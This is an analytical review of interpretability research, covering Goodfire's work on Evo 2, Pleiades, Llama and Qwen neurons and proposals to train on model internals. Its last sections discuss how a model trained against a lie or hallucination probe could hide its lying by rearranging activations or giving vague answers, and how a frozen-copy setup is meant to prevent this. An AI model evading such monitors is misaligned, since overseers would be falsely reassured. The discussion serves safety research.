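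The feature's match with protein helices is impressive for a model that never saw a protein structure, but codon use could also explain it. Some amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are more common in helices than others, and each has its own codons. A feature that responded to clusters of those codons would line up with many helices without representing folding. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing sequences that use similar codons but fold differently.

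Brixi and colleagues ran a more revealing test on feature 19746, which is active on prophages, viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. The feature was also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store snippets of viral DNA between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When the researchers replaced the snippets with scrambled DNA, the feature stayed active.

The researchers concluded that Evo 2 associates CRISPR snippets with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. The association is sensible, since real snippets in those positions often come from viruses. Scrambled DNA does not, so in that test the feature was responding to the surroundings in which viral DNA normally appears, which is a learned correlation, though a useful one.

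Researchers led by LeAnn Lindsey of the US National Library of Medicine tested the same feature on a larger scale in *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing et al., 2026). They used it to search 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool that compares DNA with known genes, scored 0.794.

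0.636 is a good result for one feature that nobody trained to find prophages. It also shows how much better a feature can look when tested on a few well-chosen genomes. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some kinds of bacteria, or may spread the prophage signal over many components, of which this feature captures only one.

### Features from untrained networks

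An autoencoder might also find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell which marked words really activated the feature.

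In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the label scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between them was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word received fresh random numbers each time it appeared. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

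A high label score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. The result applies only partly to Evo 2, whose tokens are mostly single bases. A feature that responds to one English word is easy to label, but a feature that responds to the base A would not pick out tRNA genes.

Lindsey and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training simple classifiers to tell fragments of phage DNA from bacterial DNA using Evo 2's activations. On fragments of 8,000 bases, the classifier scored 0.974 with the trained model and 0.704 with a randomly initialised copy. Training clearly taught Evo 2 something relevant, but a classifier could do fairly well even with the untrained copy's activations. The experiment used raw activations, so it doesn't show how many of Goodfire's labelled features would also appear in an untrained Evo 2.

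### The tree of life

In August 2025, Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which examined whether closely related species have similar activations. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an outside reproduction by Jake Yukich and a collaborator, describes the method and compares its own results with Goodfire's.

Goodfire took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from a standard database. For each species, it ran 4,000-base pieces covering about 5% of the genome through Evo 2. It recorded the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 bases of each piece and averaged them to get one list of numbers per species. It measured the evolutionary distance between two species by the lengths of the branches connecting them on the database's family tree.

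Goodfire then measured distance inside the model in three ways. The simplest was the angle between two species' activations. The species might lie on a curved surface, as cities do on a globe, so the second measure followed the surface instead of cutting straight through it. Goodfire linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along the links. For the third, it trained a projection that reduced the activations to a few dimensions in which angles matched evolutionary distances as closely as possible. The table gives each measure's correlation with evolutionary distance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

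| Distance inside the model | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between activations | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Goodfire measured its 0.98 on whole branches of the tree that it had held out of the projection's training. The researchers attempting the reproduction tested their projection on the same species they had trained it on, which should have made a high score easier, but got only 0.504. They had four and a half days and one graphics processor, and they used whatever species were in three chunks of Evo 2's training data. They suspected that Goodfire had covered the tree more evenly, and noted that Goodfire's post left out several details they needed to copy the method exactly. They found the same general pattern, but its strength seems to depend heavily on the choice of species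 and on data processing.

Even the higher numbers don't show that Evo 2 represents evolutionary history as such. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four bases and similar short strings of them. Averaging over many pieces of a genome preserves these patterns, so a simple count of short strings would also reflect the evolutionary tree to some extent. The trained projection shows that evolutionary distance can be recovered from the activations, but not that Evo 2 uses it.

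In the second phase of Evo 2's training, Brixi and colleagues inserted tags giving each prokaryote's lineage, from domain down to species, about every 131,000 bases. The model never had to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed. It may therefore have learned some of the evolutionary tree from the tags.

### Looking for something new

Biologists had already annotated the exons, tRNA genes and prophages and drawn the bacterial family tree, so rediscovering them is a good way to check a method. New findings are harder to confirm. Brixi and colleagues noticed that the prophage feature was active in some regions that geNomad had not marked but that contained typical prophage genes. They suggested using features to look for unexplored biological systems.

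Lindsey and colleagues checked similar leads by hand. They pooled predictions from 17 DNA models and found 305 candidate regions outside the known prophages. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others had only weak signs of a phage or were other kinds of mobile DNA. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, published on Goodfire's site, describes using a protein model to search for entirely new phage proteins. Most of the candidates turned out to be known kinds of protein that standard annotation had missed.

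Goodfire's largest project with Evo 2 deals mainly with known mechanisms. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) presented work with Mayo Clinic on which changes to human DNA cause disease. A probe on Evo 2's activations had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-base variants from ClinVar, a public database, which means it ranked a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. Other probes estimated which biological functions each variant disrupts, and a language model turned their results into a written explanation.

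This is probably the most useful of Goodfire's biology results, and it used probes instead of an autoencoder. The 0.997 score may not carry over to the roughly 2 million ClinVar variants whose effects are uncertain, because variants with known effects tend to be better studied. Goodfire acknowledged that probes trained on known annotations can reveal only known mechanisms, and suggested using autoencoders to find others.

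### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published on 28 January 2026, contains Goodfire's main claim to a new scientific finding. It examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from Prima Mente. Pleiades reads fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood, along with their methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

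Goodfire trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to find which features most affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most.

They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful across random resamplings of the training data. A simple statistical model using those 11 measures was then tested on 25 people from a separate group:

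| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The separate test group is a strength, but it has only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the score by about 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so the test gives only weak support to Goodfire's main claim that fragment length generalises better.

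The combined model scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, about the same as guessing. Goodfire took this as a sign that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's. The model would probably also fail on the Parkinson's data if it had learned a quirk in how laboratories handled the Alzheimer's samples, but its success on the separate Alzheimer's group makes this less likely. Goodfire warned that fragment length might reflect such a quirk instead of the disease, and said that tests on larger groups were under way.

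"Novel" here means only that, according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's. Researchers have used it to look for cancer since at least 2019. The autoencoder helped by pointing to one signal among many, which the research post calls "hypothesis triage".

Goodfire's sales pages make much stronger claims. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* lists as an outcome that the work "bridges foundation models to clinical validation". *Life Sciences* calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The result is promising, but it is not yet a major finding, because it comes from 25 test subjects and has no established biological mechanism.

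## Disputes over studying neurons directly and training on model internals

Goodfire's work on Llama, Evo 2 and Pleiades began with sparse autoencoders because most researchers thought a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for this view. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a second network that only approximates the model. Cammarata had helped establish the view he now rejects, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

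### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known tangled neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network ran out of neurons and put two unrelated concepts in one. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

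The other classic example is a circuit, a group of connected neurons that compute something together. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

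Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, he and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer design features that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of those neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have mixed the most unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

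The retraining is his best evidence because the two explanations predict different results. But these networks only classify images, and a language model has to represent many more kinds of information.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

When a neuron still seems to detect several different things, Cammarata usually attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, extends to a related one, and then extends again. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it extended to "diy" and then to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

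The weakness of this idea is that a clever observer can connect almost any two things after the fact. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because if the idea is right, each new pattern should be close to one the neuron already detects. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons he could find in InceptionV1's original design, and says the new patterns were reasonable and close to the old ones. It would be more convincing if researchers predicted a neuron's next pattern before it appeared. Even when the history is clear, someone monitoring the "do it yourself" neuron still has to work out which of its patterns activated it.

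For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers that it calculates from its input, x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here a is the neuron's activation, and g and u are lists of learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so SiLU(g · x) acts as a gate, while u · x can have either sign. If g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the model in opposite directions, and they may occur on quite different texts.

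Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random autoencoder features by hand and found the neurons significantly harder to interpret, because most responded in several unrelated contexts.

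Better tools may explain part of the change. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It often detected that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

### The companion study

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

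The team set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero every time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

The team also grouped each neuron's strong activations into what it calls modes, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, although the team says some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

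AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In the most demanding test, a language model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The team removed the neuron, put the predicted values in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73% of what perfect predictions would have. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect predictions would reverse 0.008 of that increase, a score of 73% would mean reversing about 0.006.

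This is better evidence than a plausible label, because an inaccurate description would produce the wrong values and leave most of the damage in place. It still leaves about a quarter of the restorable damage unexplained and covers only strong activations.

### Objections to the claim that networks are clean

MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, published before the companion study, quoted several sceptics. As *Media Monitor* summarises it, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

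The companion study partly answers Potts, since it replaces a hunch with measurements, but it does much less to answer Hilton. Knowing what each neuron responds to is useful, but it isn't enough to understand how neurons work together. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through an Anthropic fellowship. One neuron is active both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its effect, which is to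 make the model more likely to write "John".

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their effects and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result from outside Goodfire supports Cammarata. But they also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons tend to represent related concepts, so the fact is readable in principle, but nobody can find it by looking at one neuron.

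The definition of what counts as a single function matters for safety. If a neuron responds to both bomb-making and cake recipes because both involve measuring ingredients, it may be fair to say it has one function, but it would still be a poor way to detect bomb-making.

Weak activations are another point of dispute. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes. At lower strengths, the Titanic neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations. However, average loss mostly reflects ordinary text, so weak activations could matter a great deal to some of the rare behaviours that safety researchers often worry about without affecting the average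 much.

The 2.9% result may also depend on the model. Tigges's team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and left alone an extra expert that is always on. Researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Models without experts needed many more neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

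Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, so a researcher has to examine more neurons to explain a single token. This experiment can't fully support the title of inneratom-ai's post, because a model could use thousands of neurons on each token even if each one had a single clear function.

Random text may also be too easy a comparison. Even a description as vague as "American places" would usually separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones, which is why Goodfire had used harder distractors to check its Llama labels.

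High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and predictions based on its description are right for 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. The predictions would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. The 73% simulation result is therefore more informative than the 95% detection result.

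A user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, raised a related concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. Because interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, the user wanted to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A simple check would be whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The request is reasonable, because a description that works on ordinary web text might fail on the unusual inputs for which a monitor needs it.

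### Where an autoencoder may still help

Even if neurons are mostly readable, autoencoders may still be useful elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors reasons that there is much more pressure to save space in the residual stream because every layer writes to it. In neurons, computing with overlapping concepts would create too much interference. Goodfire's Llama autoencoders read the residual stream, so they could still be useful if Linsefors is right.

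She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. VPD produced fewer active components than there were neurons, and she would not expect this if neurons were packed with extra concepts.

Two other papers also make neurons look like a reasonable place to start. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of neurons performed as well as circuits made of autoencoder features, using equally few units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are trained to imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations, and concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". These results support using neurons as the baseline that an autoencoder has to beat, since neurons require no extra training. They give weaker support to the claim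 that networks are clean.

### Choosing what a model learns

If researchers can read a model's internals, they could also use them to shape its training. McGrath set out this plan in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath proposes "intentional design", in which they would see what each example is about to teach the model and accept only some of it.

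His example is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates a score for each autoencoder feature:

score = average over tokens of h × (d · G)

Here h is the feature's value on a token and d is its direction. G is the gradient, which shows how changing the activations would affect the training loss. Suppose a pirate feature has values of 2 and 1 on two tokens, and d · G is 0.3 and 0.1. Its score is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. The update most affects features with large scores. In McGrath's example, it affected features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", as well as maths and pirate speech.

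A developer could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software would match this request to the labelled features and block the corresponding part of the update. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might select which parts of the update to block for every training example.

McGrath says that the obvious way to block part of an update, subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. He says that other algorithms work and names several that inspired Goodfire, but he does not explain which one Goodfire would use or give results for the pirate example. He also concedes that developers could solve this toy problem by writing maths solutions without the pirate speech. Intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data.

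The scoring method can also miss ways the model might learn an unwanted lesson. It multiplies by the feature's current value, so a feature that is inactive on the text scores zero. Anything the autoencoder fails to capture gets no score.

Still, the problem McGrath wants to solve is real. He points to research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Developers who read the data beforehand might not predict this. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, they can't even read the data in advance.

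### Training against a detector

The main objection to this programme is that a model may learn to evade the tools developers use to inspect it. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect lying, then trains the model to lower the probe's score. The model could stop lying, or it could keep lying and change its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but the second is worse than having no probe because it falsely reassures the developer.

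McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method have this problem. To avoid it, Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) used a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and a probe on the copy's activations gives a reward for avoiding hallucinations. Training never changes the copy, so the model can't fool the probe by rearranging its own activations and can affect the reward only through what it writes.

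McGrath reports that this approach worked well at removing hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations, which is encouraging because it suggests that training had not taught the model to hide them. However, the essay gives no figures for how far hallucinations fell or how accurate the probe remained.

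Even with a frozen copy, the model might learn to evade the probe, either by writing false claims that the copy treats as true or by giving vague answers that contain few claims. Researchers can look for this by checking facts independently and measuring whether answers stay useful. Deception would be harder to check for, since outsiders have no reference for a model's intentions like the encyclopaedia they can use to check a date.

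Even if training on model internals works, it may spoil an independent test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using interpretability as a test set, a check that developers keep out of training. A model that has trained on a probe may pass the probe's test just as a student who has practised on the exam paper may get full marks without knowing the subject.

McGrath calls this "a real tension" and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs methods that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they have to run constantly. Testing happens less often, so it could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. The split is sensible, but the tools may share weaknesses. McGrath notes that the most successful methods so far all make the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so if one method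 misses a problem in a model, the others might miss it too. If Cammarata is right about neurons, studying them could provide a check that relies less on that assumption.

Goodfire's business makes it more important to keep training tools separate from final tests. The company already has an agreement to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It may not use probes as rewards there, but a frontier lab would have good commercial reasons to want a tool that quickly removes visible faults. If Goodfire supplied both the training tool and the final test, it would have a reason to report that the two were independent enough. An outside evaluator with its own methods would be a better judge of their independence.

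McGrath writes that the proposed safeguards are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run. Goodfire's current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours, and features may change their meaning as the model learns, which would make their labels out of date. But he argues that ruling the research out too early could also rule out solutions, as the frozen-copy result suggests. That is a good case for running such experiments on small models, but not yet for using the method on a frontier model whose developers also depend on interpretability to judge whether it is safe.

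Developers could get some of the benefit with less risk if they used the feature scores to change the data but not the training algorithm. If the scores showed that a set of maths solutions would also teach pirate speech, they could rewrite the solutions and train as usual. People could read the new examples and judge the change. This would still put the independent check at some risk, because developers who kept rewriting data until a probe no longer detected a problem would be selecting for models that pass the probe.
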